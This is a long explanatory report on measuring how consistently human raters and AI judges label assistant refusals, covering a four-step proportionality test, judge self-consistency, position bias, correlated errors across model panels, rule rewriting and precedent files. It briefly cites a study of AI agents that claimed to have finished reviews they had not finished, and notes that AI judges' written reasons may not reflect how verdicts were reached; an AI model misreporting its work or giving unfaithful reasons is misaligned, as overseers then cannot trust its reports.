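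The explanation fits less well with the 2016 experiment. If politics had affected only the balancing step, adding three neutral steps should have made the final verdict less political. Suppose about 68% of both hawks and doves had passed the plan on the other three steps, regardless of how they answered the balancing question. Approval would have fallen from 75.9% to about 52%, as it did, but the effect of politics would have roughly halved, from −1.02 to about −0.5. The observed effect was −1.29. So either politics also influenced the earlier answers, or people who failed the plan on balancing tended to fail it on other steps for the same reasons.

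The legitimate aim step could account for part of this, since whether a killing has a worthy goal is not really a factual question. The appendix adjusts for politics at each step but doesn't report how much it mattered at each, so readers can't tell whether politics also affected judgments of suitability and necessity. The experts also had no way to check whether the strike would work or whether a milder plan existed, so they had to guess, and their sympathies could easily have shaped their guesses.

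A better explanation is therefore that splitting helps when raters can settle a smaller question by consulting something other than their own judgement, such as a public record, a definition or a list of permitted alternatives. It is not enough for the question to be factual. Raters can answer "Is this address on the council's website?" by checking the website. "Would a determined person find the address anyway?" is also a factual question, but two raters could argue about it for a long time.

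Steps can still be useful when they don't raise agreement. Two raters who disagree about an overall verdict may not know why, but if they each answered four questions, they can at least see which answers differ. That benefit depends on keeping the answers separate, though, and the necessity results from 2016 suggest that a poorly worded question could lead a developer to fix the wrong step.

### The missing experiment

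A direct test would have to separate the effect of the steps from the effect of clearer instructions, which were probably mixed together in the hate speech study. That takes four groups of raters, assigned at random, who all judge the same refusals:

| | Brief instructions | Detailed definitions and examples |
|---|---|---|
| One overall question | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| Four separate steps | Group 3 | Group 4 |

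Groups 2 and 4 would need the same definitions and examples. If raters in Group 4 agreed with each other more than those in Group 2, splitting the test into steps would have increased agreement. If the two groups agreed equally well, and more than Groups 1 and 3, the developer could keep the definitions and drop the steps, which would save raters a lot of time. Groups 1 and 2 should never see the four steps, unlike the lawyers in 2016. With 20 people in each group, the experiment would need 80 raters, 20 more than Röttger and colleagues used.

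The choice of refusals matters as much as the choice of groups. In half of them, raters should be likely to disagree about a fact they can check, such as whether an address is public. In the other half, the researchers should state the facts so that raters face only a difficult choice between values. If the explanation is right, the steps will raise agreement in the first half and barely affect it in the second. An increase in both halves would suggest that the steps also help people weigh values.

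Raw agreement would be a poor measure for this comparison, because requiring a refusal to pass all four steps lowers the share that raters accept, which changes how often they agree by chance. The researchers would need to report chance-corrected agreement and the agreement on each label. The steps could also increase agreement just by making raters more mechanical, so the researchers should change relevant facts in some of the cases to see whether the raters' answers change. They should also ask raters in Groups 3 and 4 for an overall verdict after the fourth step, to see how often it contradicts their answers to the steps.

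An easier start would be to reanalyze the data from 2016. About 20 experts read each version of the strike plan, and all answered the same five questions. Anyone with access to the individual answers could calculate how often two experts agreed at each step, on the four-step verdict, and on the overall rating. The fixed order of the questions would still be a problem, but the calculated rates would replace the rough figures of 50% and 68%.

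## How far AI judges agree with each other and with people

Testing the four steps properly on people would take about 80 raters. An AI judge could assess the same refusals under all four sets of instructions in an afternoon, and developers already use such judges to produce preference labels. This speed is useful only if the judge's answers are consistent and resemble those careful people would give.

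### One judge, asked again

A language model picks each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of zero, the model should always pick the most likely word, and so give the same verdict whenever it is asked the same question. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four small open models compared 100 pairs of responses at this setting, and repeating the question changed none of their verdicts.

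Larger models accessed through a cloud service are less consistent. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four of them ten times on the same comparisons at temperature zero. On one set of test questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 flipped 0.13% of its verdicts, Gemini 2.5 Pro flipped about 5%, and the least consistent judge flipped nearly 10%. Ayyagari did not isolate the cause, but suspects rounding differences that depend on which other requests the servers are handling.

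Flips are concentrated in a few comparisons, and most comparisons never flip. Where Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdict flipped at all, it did so about 40% of the time, which is close to chance. Together with the average flip rate of 5%, that implies its verdict was unstable on roughly one comparison in eight. Response A flatly refuses, B withholds the council member's address but gives the office contact, and C hands over the address. The verdict is probably stable between A and B but may well flip between B and C.

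A newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, did better on a different task in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026). The model read 774 reports by AI agents that had not finished a review, and decided whether each agent had admitted this, kept quiet about it or claimed to have finished. It classified every report eight times and gave the same answer each time for 91.1% of them. For 43 of the other 69 reports, its answers varied between keeping quiet and claiming to have finished. A sharper definition of the line between those two categories might have removed much of the inconsistency.

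*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) used harder material, 29 pairs of good responses that differed mainly in style. Two small, older OpenAI models judged each pair 50 times at the default temperature of 1. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the model's most common verdict on the same pair. On one question 56% did, which is possible because the judges could also declare a tie. Yagubyan varied the order of the two responses between trials, so some of this inconsistency may be due to order rather than chance.

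Repeating the question and taking the majority verdict makes the result more stable. In Yagubyan's data, 11 votes were enough, on average, to match the 50-vote verdict 95% of the time. But a majority verdict doesn't show how close the vote was. For a choice like B against C, a developer would do better to keep the count, so that a 6–5 split has less influence on the assistant's training than an 11–0 split.

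### Changing the order or the wording

The small models that never changed a verdict on a repeat were much less reliable than that suggests. When *Will the Judge Flip?* swapped the order of the two responses, they changed between 19 and 47 of the 100 verdicts, depending on the model.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured self-agreement and position bias in 21 models. Qwen 3 8B agreed with its own earlier verdicts almost perfectly (0.992), but it also favoured one position more strongly than any other model, with the first response's win rate 19 percentage points away from an even split. The two results are compatible because a judge that always picked the first response would agree with itself perfectly, regardless of what the responses said.

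Most of the stronger models leaned much less. Claude Opus 4.6 leaned by 0.4 points and Gemini 3.1 Pro by 3.8, though GPT-5.4 still leaned by 8.3. Norman and colleagues switched off the step-by-step reasoning that some of these models normally do before answering, so the models might behave differently in ordinary use. Even a judge with no overall lean can change individual verdicts when the order of the responses changes. The median model did so in 9% of comparisons on MT-Bench, the older set of AI responses with human labels, and in 17% on JudgeBench, a harder set whose questions have objectively correct answers.

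The effect of response order is easy to control. If B always appears first, a judge that favours the first response will seem to prefer B, and an assistant trained on its verdicts will learn that false preference. Randomising the order turns the bias into noise, and showing the judge each pair in both orders reveals which verdicts depend on order.

Wording is harder to control because nobody can try every possible phrasing. When Yagubyan reworded the judging prompt without changing its meaning, in a test on ten questions, the majority verdict changed in 25% of cases. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) reports more encouraging results for safety work. Judges were mostly consistent on two safety benchmarks but less so on a third benchmark, Persuade, where one model's accuracy under paraphrase was only 40%. Safety benchmarks may contain many answers that are plainly harmful or plainly harmless,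 whereas requests for a council member's address are less clear-cut.

Irrelevant facts can also change an AI judge's decision. Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on Trial*, had 16 models sentence defendants in Chinese criminal cases, then changed details that should make no difference, such as the defendant's sex or whether the court broadcast the trial online. They found inconsistency throughout. This is a demanding test, because a prison term in months can shift slightly where a yes-or-no label would stay the same. Surprisingly, the more inconsistent models tended to be less biased. Their sentences varied, but not consistently against one group.

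### Three models, one rulebook

Different models disagree with each other much more than one model disagrees with itself. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's full Model Spec to Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and asked them whether 5,000 responses from OpenAI's models complied with it. Claude flagged 48.1% of the responses as non-compliant or ambiguous, o3 35.5% and Gemini 36.5%. Claude and o3 agreed on 67.5% of responses, Claude and Gemini on 72.4%, and o3 and Gemini on 76.8%. Fleiss' kappa across all three was 0.42.

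Claude was the strictest judge, but strictness explains only part of the disagreement. Given these figures, about 22% of all responses must have been flagged by Claude but passed by o3, and about 10% flagged by o3 but passed by Claude. If Claude had only applied a stricter standard, the second number would be close to zero. Zhang and colleagues also found that no judge was consistently strict or lenient.

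Random variation in each judge's verdicts probably explains little of the disagreement either. On average, two of these judges disagreed on about 28% of responses, while Gemini 2.5 Pro flipped only about 5% of its own verdicts in Ayyagari's tests. The tasks differ, and compliance with a long rulebook may be harder to judge consistently, but most of the disagreement seems to come from lasting differences between models.

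The researchers' examples suggest what those differences are. A parent asked for a home science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change, and an OpenAI model supplied one. The o3 judge passed the response because nothing in it was false, but Claude flagged it as inaccurate because it left out well-established theories. The factual accuracy rule does not specify whether an omission counts as an inaccuracy, an ambiguity similar to the one He and colleagues describe in "minimize harm".

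Another example is closer to labelling refusals. A user wanted a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust rewritten in slang and emojis to share with friends, and the assistant declined out of respect for the story. Gemini accepted the refusal as polite pushback, which the Model Spec allows. Claude flagged it because the Model Spec lets users transform their own material. Both judges relied on real rules that applied, so their disagreement was about balancing, specifically which rule should take priority.

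Zhang and colleagues wrote their requests to force a choice between two values, so ordinary requests should produce more agreement than this. Developers have since replaced all three judges with stronger models. Stronger models may misread fewer rules, but there is no particular reason to expect them to agree where the rulebook leaves the answer open.

Agreement on compliance can also hide important differences between responses. When a user in danger asked how to build tools for self-defence, every OpenAI model refused to explain how to make a gun from household items. All the responses passed the compliance check, though some suggested other ways to stay safe and others offered nothing else. A judge that checks only whether a response breaks the rules may therefore treat responses A and B as equal, although the necessity step clearly distinguishes them.

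### Matching people's preferences

Norman and colleagues also compared each model's verdicts with existing labels. On MT-Bench, where the labels record which response people preferred, kappa ranged from 0.38 to 0.51. On JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct, it ranged from 0.27 to 0.88. Newer models improved far more on the second than on the first:

| Judge | Kappa with human preferences (MT-Bench) | Kappa with correct answers (JudgeBench) |
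|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4.1 (2025) | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| GPT-5.4 (2026) | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | 0.49 | 0.88 |

One would expect this if questions of preference have no single right answer for a better model to find. Raters often disagree about which response is better, as they did in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and no judge can agree closely with people who disagree among themselves. For the proportionality test, this pattern suggests that better models will help most where a question has a checkable answer, as questions of suitability and necessity sometimes do, and least at the balancing step.

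Raw agreement makes AI judges look better than kappa does. On MT-Bench, the best judges matched the human label about 85% of the time. Chance agreement cannot fully explain the gap between 85% and a kappa near 0.5, although Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to it. If three labels were equally common, chance agreement would be one third, and 85% raw agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78. The 85% also leaves out comparisons that people called ties, and judges probably do worst on these.

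Chen and colleagues built a predictor that used only surface features of the responses, and it matched 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench. An AI judge could therefore agree with people fairly often on such a test just by favouring the same kind of presentation, without judging the substance.

### Free-expression cases in Strasbourg

*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* is the closest study to proportionality labelling. It tested GPT-5.4 on recent freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Given the facts and the relevant national law, the model wrote an assessment and predicted whether the Court would find a violation.

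The researchers used three prompts to request an assessment. One supplied no steps. Another gave four steps written by a legal expert: whether the state had interfered with expression, whether a law allowed the interference, whether it had a legitimate aim, and whether it was necessary in a democratic society. For the third, GPT-5.4 derived its own steps from the Court's official guide to freedom of expression and then followed them. The expert's list differs slightly from the test used for refusals because it has no separate suitability step and combines necessity with balancing.

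Three senior law students and three AI judges (GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7) then compared GPT-5.4's assessments with the Court's own reasoning. They recorded whether each step was present, rated how thorough it was from 1 to 5, and rated how concise the whole assessment was. A missing step scored zero for thoroughness. The students rated 60 assessments from 22 cases.

| Prompt | Thoroughness, students | Thoroughness, AI judges | Correct predictions |
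|---|---|---|---|
| No steps supplied | 3.95 | 3.61 | 18 of 22 (82%) |
| Expert's steps | 4.45 | 4.13 | 17 of 22 (77%) |
| Steps from the Court's guide | 4.22 | 4.00 | 17 of 22 (77%) |

Both groups rated the reasoning higher when the steps were supplied, but the predictions did not improve. Accuracy was 82% without the steps and 77% with them, a difference of one case, which is too small to show that the steps did harm. Predicting a violation every time would also have given 17 correct predictions, or 77%. Thoroughness was almost unrelated to accuracy, with average scores of 4.27 for assessments with correct predictions and 4.20 for those with wrong ones.

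The experiment is a weak test of whether steps help, because GPT-5.4 mostly went through them without being told to. The students found 96% of the steps in the assessments written without any list. The 2016 experiment had a similar problem, since the lawyers had already answered the step questions when they gave an overall rating. The expert's prompt, as printed, also has one instruction backwards, which is to predict a violation if the interference *can* be defended as necessary. GPT-5.4's score suggests that it mostly ignored that instruction, but the result for that prompt warrants some extra caution.

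The students thought the fourth step, which covers necessity and balancing, was the weakest under every prompt. In *Tergek v. Türkiye*, for example, a prison withheld 61 pages printed from the internet that a prisoner's wife had sent him. The Court accepted this because staff could not reasonably check large numbers of printouts for hidden messages. GPT-5.4 missed that practical point, and its fourth step scored 2 out of 5 in the assessments shown for this case. The AI judges, by contrast, gave their lowest marks to the legitimate aim step for two of the three prompts.

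The agreement figures depend heavily on what the raters were judging:

| What they rated | Students with each other | AI judges with each other | Each AI judge with the students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a step is present | 97% raw agreement, kappa 0.14 | not given | 96–98% raw agreement |
| How thorough the step is | alpha 0.09 | alpha 0.41 | correlation 0.16–0.33 |
| How concise the assessment is | alpha 0.11 | alpha 0.08 | correlation 0.23–0.28 |

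The AI judges agreed with each other on thoroughness much more than the students did, but none of them followed the students' average closely. The researchers conclude that the judges are reliable but not valid, and that they share a pattern of judgement that differs from the human one.

That may be true, but the students' ratings are too noisy to establish it. Most were 4s and 5s, and two students landed within a point of each other 87% of the time, so their low alpha is partly the prevalence problem again. It still means that their ratings hardly distinguished one assessment from another. If alpha is treated as a measure of reliability, a standard formula gives the reliability of an average of three such ratings:

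3 × 0.09 / (1 + 2 × 0.09) ≈ 0.23

Even a perfect judge would then be expected to correlate with the students' average at only about √0.23, or 0.48. By comparison, GPT-5.5's correlation of 0.33 looks fairly good, but Claude's 0.16 still looks low.

The judges' higher alpha could also come from their wider spread of scores. The spread was especially wide for the prompt without steps, where the judges marked 8% of steps as missing and the students only 4%. Each missing step scored zero, and a few shared zeros can raise alpha considerably. Twenty-two cases and three students are too few to tell whether the judges share a blind spot or noticed real differences that the students missed. More students and more clearly bad assessments would help settle this.

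### Checklists for AI judges

A common remedy for inconsistent judges is to replace one broad question with several narrow ones. Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026), in *GIM*, did this for 528 of 820 reasoning problems. Experts broke each ideal answer into separate criteria, typically six, which a judge marks one at a time. Each criterion should make sense without the ideal answer beside it, as in "Calculates the length of side AB as 12 meters".

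Five AI judges scored the whole set, and their scores correlated at 0.92 on average. Correlation doesn't measure differences in leniency, and some judges' average scores were up to 8.2 percentage points higher than others'. Patel and colleagues could adjust for that when ranking models, but a pass-or-fail label on a refusal would still depend on which judge gave it. The researchers had also rewritten criteria that left judges unsure, and spent about 11 hours of expert time on each problem. They did not compare the checklists with a single overall score, so their results don't show how much of the agreement came from splitting the task into a checklist and how much came from writing the criteria carefully.

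Two legal studies cited in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* come closer to that comparison. Chlapanis and colleagues, working on Greek bar exams, found that AI judges matched human experts only when the judges had rubrics tied to particular passages of the answer. Enguehard and colleagues split legal answers into small points and reported a better correlation with experts. Both results support splitting answers into parts, at least for answers that an expert can mark against known content.

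The benefit shrinks as the criteria become more subjective. In the Strasbourg study, the AI judges almost always matched the students on whether a step was present. They agreed moderately with each other on thoroughness but very little on conciseness (alpha = 0.08). DeepSeek consistently scored conciseness generously, while Claude consistently scored it severely. All the judges had the same definition of conciseness, the absence of irrelevant information, but applying it requires deciding what is relevant.

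Published behaviour rules show the same contrast. In *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), AI judges applied one rule at a time, with examples of responses that followed the rule and responses that broke it. OpenAI's rule on the style of refusals asked for a brief apology, a short statement that the assistant could not help, and no preaching. The researchers found this straightforward to evaluate. Another rule told assistants to help prevent imminent harm, but to stick to a disclaimer and generic advice. Here the narrow question led the judges to follow the rule's wording at the expense of its purpose. They failed responses that explained how to perform CPR because the instructions were too specific, although CPR is what would prevent the harm.

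A checklist for refusals could go wrong in a similar way. "Does the response give another way to contact the council member?" is a good criterion because any judge can check the response for one. "Does the explanation consider the user's interest in protesting?" looks equally precise and would probably get high agreement, but it only checks that the explanation mentions the protest. GPT-5.4 produced nearly every legal step but reasoned thinly at the most important one, so a response could score highly on such a checklist without really balancing the interests.

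### When models share their mistakes

Developers often use several AI judges from different companies and treat a unanimous verdict as strong evidence. This is sound if the judges make independent mistakes, because nine judges that are each right 70% of the time would then almost never all be wrong on the same case.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested whether AI judges make errors independently of one another. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, on 1,000 items that 100 people had already labelled. Kohli counted a verdict as wrong if it differed from the human majority. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. When the panel was unanimous, it was right 90.9% of the time, compared with an expected rate above 99.9% for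 independent judges.

The value of such a panel depends on φ, the average correlation between the judges' errors. A panel of k judges is worth about as many independent votes as

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. More judges of the same kind would hardly help, since the figure cannot exceed 1/φ, or about 2.6. The same calculation gave between 4.0 and 5.8 votes for human annotators across three sets of items. The full panel of AI judges was right on 72.0% of items, and its best single member on 71.8%.

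Judging whether sentences contradict each other is not legal reasoning. Some of these "errors" may also be reasonable minority readings, since a third of the items came from those that divided people most. But a minority reading that every model shares is still a problem for a developer who wants AI labels to stand in for people's, because a panel's labels would look like consensus.

Kohli measured how much the models' errors overlap but not why. Shared training is the obvious guess, and a plausible one, because models from different companies learn from much of the same text and their developers often reward similar behaviour. Shared training could affect refusals. If every model has learned in safety training that giving out a home address is wrong, a panel would choose B over C even if the council had already published the address. Alpha would be high, but every label would fail at the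 suitability step.

The Strasbourg result could be an example of this, because the three AI judges came from different companies and still agreed with each other more than with the students. But models do not always agree, as the three judges in the study by Zhang and colleagues show. Disagreement between models is fairly good evidence that a case or rule is unclear, while a developer can learn much less from agreement.

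### Rules, sympathy and stated reasons

Models may also share a particular idea of how judges behave. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) repeated an experiment in which 31 American federal judges decided a simulated war-crimes appeal. The original researchers varied whether an earlier decision supported the conviction, which is legally relevant, and whether the defendant was remorseful or contemptuous, which should not be. The human judges did not follow the precedent to any significant degree, but they were harder on the contemptuous defendant.

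GPT-4o did roughly the opposite. It decided each of the four versions 25 times. It upheld the conviction in 49 of 50 runs when precedent supported it, and about 22 percentage points less often when precedent pointed the other way. The defendant's character made no significant difference. Law students who took the same test showed a similar pattern. Posner and Saran suggest that models absorb the official account of judging, in which judges simply apply rules, because it dominates their training text.

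The contrast is less sharp than it seems. GPT-4o upheld roughly three quarters of the convictions that should have been reversed under precedent. It also worked from summaries of the longest documents, which may have left out subtler signs of remorse. Posner and Saran reran the test on newer models, and in 12 of 14 reruns the results stayed closer to the students' than to the judges'. But in four of the eight reruns where a model read the full documents, sympathy affected the decisions, once in the reverse direction. GPT-4.1's decisions followed precedent at one temperature and went against it at another.

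A preference for written rules would suit a developer who has already done the weighing and wants a judge to apply the result. It helps less at the balancing step, where there is no rule to follow, and the CPR example shows that it can produce bad results even when a rule exists.

The same experiment gives reason to doubt the explanations that AI judges write. Posner and Saran took the version with a remorseful defendant and a precedent in favour of conviction, and told GPT-4o to decide as a legal realist, someone who thinks policy and morality properly influence judges. GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time, as it had before, but now explained the result in terms of policy and the realities of war. Since the verdict stayed the same when the reasons changed, at least one set of reasons probably didn't produce the verdict.

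In another variation, GPT-4o assessed the original conviction in the role of a legal scholar. This time the defendant's character affected its verdicts, but its explanations never mentioned sympathy. According to the article, this made the model more like the human judges, but it also reports that GPT-4o was harsher on the sympathetic defendant, the reverse of what the judges did. The human judges never mentioned sympathy either, so people's stated reasons can be just as incomplete. That is a reason for developers not to hold AI judges to a standard that human raters also fail.

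With some models, most of the reasoning is hidden. In the Strasbourg study, GPT-5.4 used between 1,700 and 3,500 tokens (word fragments) per case on internal reasoning that OpenAI does not show, and about 1,000 to 1,300 on the assessment that the students read. The four paragraphs of that assessment may describe how the model reached its prediction, or the model may have written them to fit a prediction it had already made.

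Calculating the verdict from the judge's four answers, instead of asking for it separately, would ensure that the answers determine the label. A judge could still decide against a refusal at the start and then fail it at any step, regardless of that step's question. Changing one fact at a time and seeing which answers change is a better check for this than reading the judge's explanation.

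## How to pilot the test, revise it and label what stays disputed

Before labelling thousands of refusals, a developer can try the test on about a hundred to find out which of the four questions raters disagree on. The pilot should use the same kind of raters as the full project, because agreement among law professors would be a poor guide to agreement among crowd workers.

### Setting up the first round

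The first task is to turn each step into a question about the case at hand, with a fixed set of answers. For refusals to share personal information, the questions might be:

| Step | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate aim | Does the refusal protect someone from a harm on the attached list? | yes, no |
| Suitability | Does withholding this information make that harm less likely? | yes, no, cannot tell |
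| Necessity | Does the other response protect as well while giving the user more? | yes, no |
| Balancing | How does the user's loss compare with what the refusal protects? | five points, from "far smaller" to "far greater" |

If the answer to the third question is "yes", the refusal fails. The developer should also decide in advance what a tie at the balancing step means, since that choice alone can greatly change agreement.

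It is harder to decide whether to allow a neutral answer. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, asked 24 language models to choose between pairs of values. When the models could also answer "equal preference" or "depends", they gave one of these neutral answers in 48.2% to 100% of comparisons, depending on the model. A forced choice would have hidden this indecision. But some models stayed neutral in nearly every concrete dilemma, which left too few decisions to rank the values. People may be more decisive, but a safe compromise is to ask raters which way they lean and then whether it was a close call. Raters who say the answer depends on a missing fact should name that fact.

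The pilot should include clear cases, which help distinguish careful raters from careless ones, and hard cases, because raters will agree on easy ones however the test is worded. For example, refusing to give the town hall's opening hours should clearly fail, and withholding a home address from someone who has just threatened the occupant should clearly pass. Some cases should fail at each step, because a chance-corrected agreement figure means little for a step that every case passes. A few cases should come in pairs that differ in a single fact.

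Several raters then each label every case alone, in a different random order. They could first sign a declaration about rights, which reduced political bias in the Polish experiment. Five raters are better than three because three can only split 2–1, and as *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* points out, such a split may mean only that one person misread the text. A few weeks later, the same raters label some of the cases again without seeing their earlier answers.

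### One round with invented figures

Suppose five raters label 100 refusals, including several about the council member's address, and label 20 of them again three weeks later. The figures are invented. The raters score balancing simply as pass or fail, and none of them answers "cannot tell".

| Step | Share passed | Raters match each other | Alpha | Raters match themselves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
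| Legitimate aim | 90% | 95% | 0.72 | 97% |
| Suitability | 70% | 74% | 0.38 | 93% |
| Necessity | 50% | 86% | 0.72 | 92% |
| Balancing | 60% | 72% | 0.42 | 80% |

Suitability and balancing both have a low alpha, but probably for different reasons. On suitability, raters disagree with each other 26% of the time but with themselves only 7% of the time, so about 19 of the 26 points come from lasting differences between raters. On balancing, the figures are 28% and 20%, so most of the disagreement comes from raters changing their own answers. Twenty repeated cases give only rough estimates, but the contrast is large enough to act on.

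The developer therefore starts with suitability and reads the disputed cases. In about 30 of them, the address is already online somewhere obscure, such as an old planning application. Two raters treat any such address as public, so they think withholding it achieves nothing. The other three count an address as public only if it is on the council's website. Both readings are defensible, and the question doesn't specify which one to use.

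The new wording is "Could a stranger find this address within five minutes by searching for the person's name?" Raters also get a saved copy of the search results, so they can check instead of guessing. A "yes" now means the refusal fails the suitability step.

The second round needs new refusals, because the developer wrote the new wording to fit the old ones. It also needs some new raters, and a comparison group that keeps the old wording, to show how much of any improvement is due to practice. Suppose alpha on suitability is now 0.76 with the new wording and 0.41 with the old, while alpha on balancing has risen only from 0.42 to 0.44. The rewrite has then improved agreement on suitability. Worked examples might make the balancing ratings more consistent, and averaging more labels per case would too, but rewriting the suitability question again would not.

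Revising the guidelines after a pilot does not always raise agreement. *HarmPot* (2024) describes a pilot in which three raters judged how much offline harm about 500 social media posts might cause. Chance-corrected agreement was only 0.25. The researchers merged overlapping categories and clarified the guidelines, but agreement stayed low. After group discussions, they concluded that most of the disagreements were reasonable, stopped pushing for agreement and decided to publish each rater's labels. That is sensible for a research dataset, but a developer who does the same still has to decide what the assistant will do in disputed cases.

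### Fifty-six rules and five AI judges

A pilot with AI judges can be much larger. He and colleagues rephrased 56 of the principles Anthropic had published for its Claude models as rules beginning "Your response must". Five open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families then judged whether the replies in 1,000 real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. On 20 of the rules, the models were not unanimous in more than half the conversations.

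The worst rule required responses to clearly recognize a right to equality and fair treatment, and the models were divided on it in 94% of conversations. The average entropy was 0.81, which implies that roughly half of the divided conversations split 3–2 and the rest 4–1. A likely reason is that most conversations have nothing to do with equality. A soup recipe, for example, neither recognizes nor denies anyone's right to fair treatment. He and colleagues note that Constitutional AI includes no explicit check on whether a rule applies to the situation. Adding the answer "does not apply" might have removed much of this disagreement.

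Their first remedy was to tell the judges how to read the rule. They adapted 12 methods of interpretation from *Reading Law*, a book by Antonin Scalia and Bryan Garner. The "narrow" method keeps to the ordinary meaning of the words, "broad" follows the rule's purpose, and "negative implication" assumes that anything missing from a list is missing deliberately. The five models then judged 5,000 conversations under the five most disputed rules, once without instructions and once with each method. The table gives the average entropy:

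| What the response must do | No method | Best method | Worst method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognize a right to equality | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Show a desire only for humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Show flexibility and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| Assume little about the user | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Show caution | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.57 |

Nearly every method reduced disagreement at least slightly, but none was best throughout. Negative implication reduced disagreement most on equality and human control but was the least helpful method for the rule about assumptions. Plenty of disagreement also remained (for comparison, a 4–1 split has an entropy of 0.72). The choice of method affected the verdicts as well as how often the models agreed. Without instructions, the models usually leaned towards broad readings, so leaving the method open is not neutral. A developer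 who tells raters to read "privacy" broadly also makes B, which withholds the address, more likely to win.

The second remedy was to rewrite the rule. Qwen2.5-32B simulated 12 interpreters by judging each conversation with 12 different methods of interpretation. A smaller model proposed new wordings to increase agreement among them. In one version, the smaller model saw three difficult conversations and wrote ten candidates per round, and the candidate that produced the least disagreement went through to the next round. In the other, the smaller model learned to propose wordings through reinforcement learning, with 80% of the reward for agreement and 20% for staying close to the original text.

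He and colleagues applied this to the five rules on which the 12 interpreters disagreed most, and tested the results on 5,000 conversations that had played no part in the rewriting. These are the average entropies for the best wordings that also kept the original meaning:

| Subject of the rule | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Torture, slavery and cruelty | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Privacy, reputation and property | 0.345 | 0.096 |
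| Freedom of thought, expression and religion | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Overall threats to humanity | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Long-term risks for humanity | 0.337 | 0.016 |

Seven people checked whether the rewrites had changed the rules' meaning. A majority accepted all five rewrites from a model that had trained on all five rules together. Most rewrites from the method without training failed the check. That method turned the rule about long-term risks into a requirement to include "at least one original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme". Interpreters can easily agree on whether a response contains a song, so a developer should never judge a rewrite by agreement alone.

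Even the accepted rewrites may have succeeded partly because they require less. Three of the five turned a duty into a prohibition. The original privacy rule required the assistant to "respect everyone's privacy", among other things, while the new one only prohibits infringing upon anyone's privacy. Most everyday replies infringe nobody's privacy, so all 12 interpreters can pass them. This is a real improvement if the drafters meant a prohibition. It helps much less in the council member's case, because whether giving out the address "infringes" privacy is as unclear as before.

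The two remedies can't be ranked because the researchers tested them on different rules and with different panels. Twelve readings by one model are also not equivalent to readings by 12 people, and nobody measured whether human raters agreed more under the new wordings. He and colleagues say that greater consistency doesn't guarantee a match with what the rule's author intended. The method seems most useful to developers as a cheap way to find ambiguous questions. People should then test the new wording on hard cases.

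### Decided cases as precedent

Courts deal with gaps in their rules partly by following earlier decisions. A labelling project could do the same by keeping a precedent file that records the label for each decided case, the step of the test that settled it and the facts that mattered.

Caputo (2026) argues in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* that decided cases make vague principles more definite. A model told only to be fair will apply whatever "fair" meant in its training data, but a varied set of decisions shows it where people draw the line between fair and unfair. People can also agree on a case's result without agreeing on the reasons, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an incompletely theorized agreement. One rater may choose B because privacy comes first and another because a protest outside the office would work just as well, but both can accept B as a precedent.

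The difficulty, which Caputo takes from Sunstein, is that any two cases have countless similarities and differences. Suppose the file contains a decision to withhold the council member's address, and the next user wants to protest outside a landlord's home. The landlord has power over the protesters, as the council member does, but doesn't hold public office, and the earlier decision can't show which of these facts matters.

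One answer, from the researchers whose work Caputo discusses, is to have experts name the features that matter, such as the user's age, and then create cases that vary one feature at a time. Caputo, who has since begun working with them, objects that the experts' choices then limit what the model can learn. Caputo would let the public debate which similarities count. A labelling project could partly address the problem with less work by recording, with each decision, a fact that would have reversed it.

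In *Case Law Grounding*, Chen and Zhang (2023) compared using precedents with consulting written rules. Thirty-five members of three Reddit communities decided whether to keep or remove comments, and 60 people from two population groups rated how toxic posts were. In the precedent method, software found 15 similar past cases, participants marked the true precedents, and the marked cases determined the verdict.

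In four of the five groups, verdicts that had to follow precedents matched the group's own recorded decisions more often than verdicts based on rules, by 16.0 to 23.3 percentage points. When a language model did the same task, the gain in those groups was 20.8 to 32.9 points. Participants had also given their own verdicts after reading the past cases, without having to follow them. In the same four groups, these free verdicts were not significantly more accurate than verdicts based on rules, so the gain apparently came from requiring people to follow the precedents rather than from showing them examples. In the fifth group, a community whose members ask whether they behaved badly, free verdicts were 20.0 points more accurate than verdicts based on rules, while binding precedents brought no significant gain.

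The experiment measured accuracy, not agreement between raters, but the two are related. If two raters on a keep-or-remove question each go from 65% to 85% accuracy, and their mistakes are independent, they will agree about 75% of the time instead of 55%. So precedents probably raise agreement too. However, "accurate" here means consistent with the group's earlier decisions, and if those decisions were biased, raters bound by them would repeat the bias. Raters should be able to depart from a precedent if they name the difference that justifies it, and a reviewer should read those explanations.

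### When raters talk it over

In the Myanmar project, raters who discussed their labels came to agree more, but that doesn't show that their answers improved. A stricter test is whether a discussion produces something that helps raters who weren't there.

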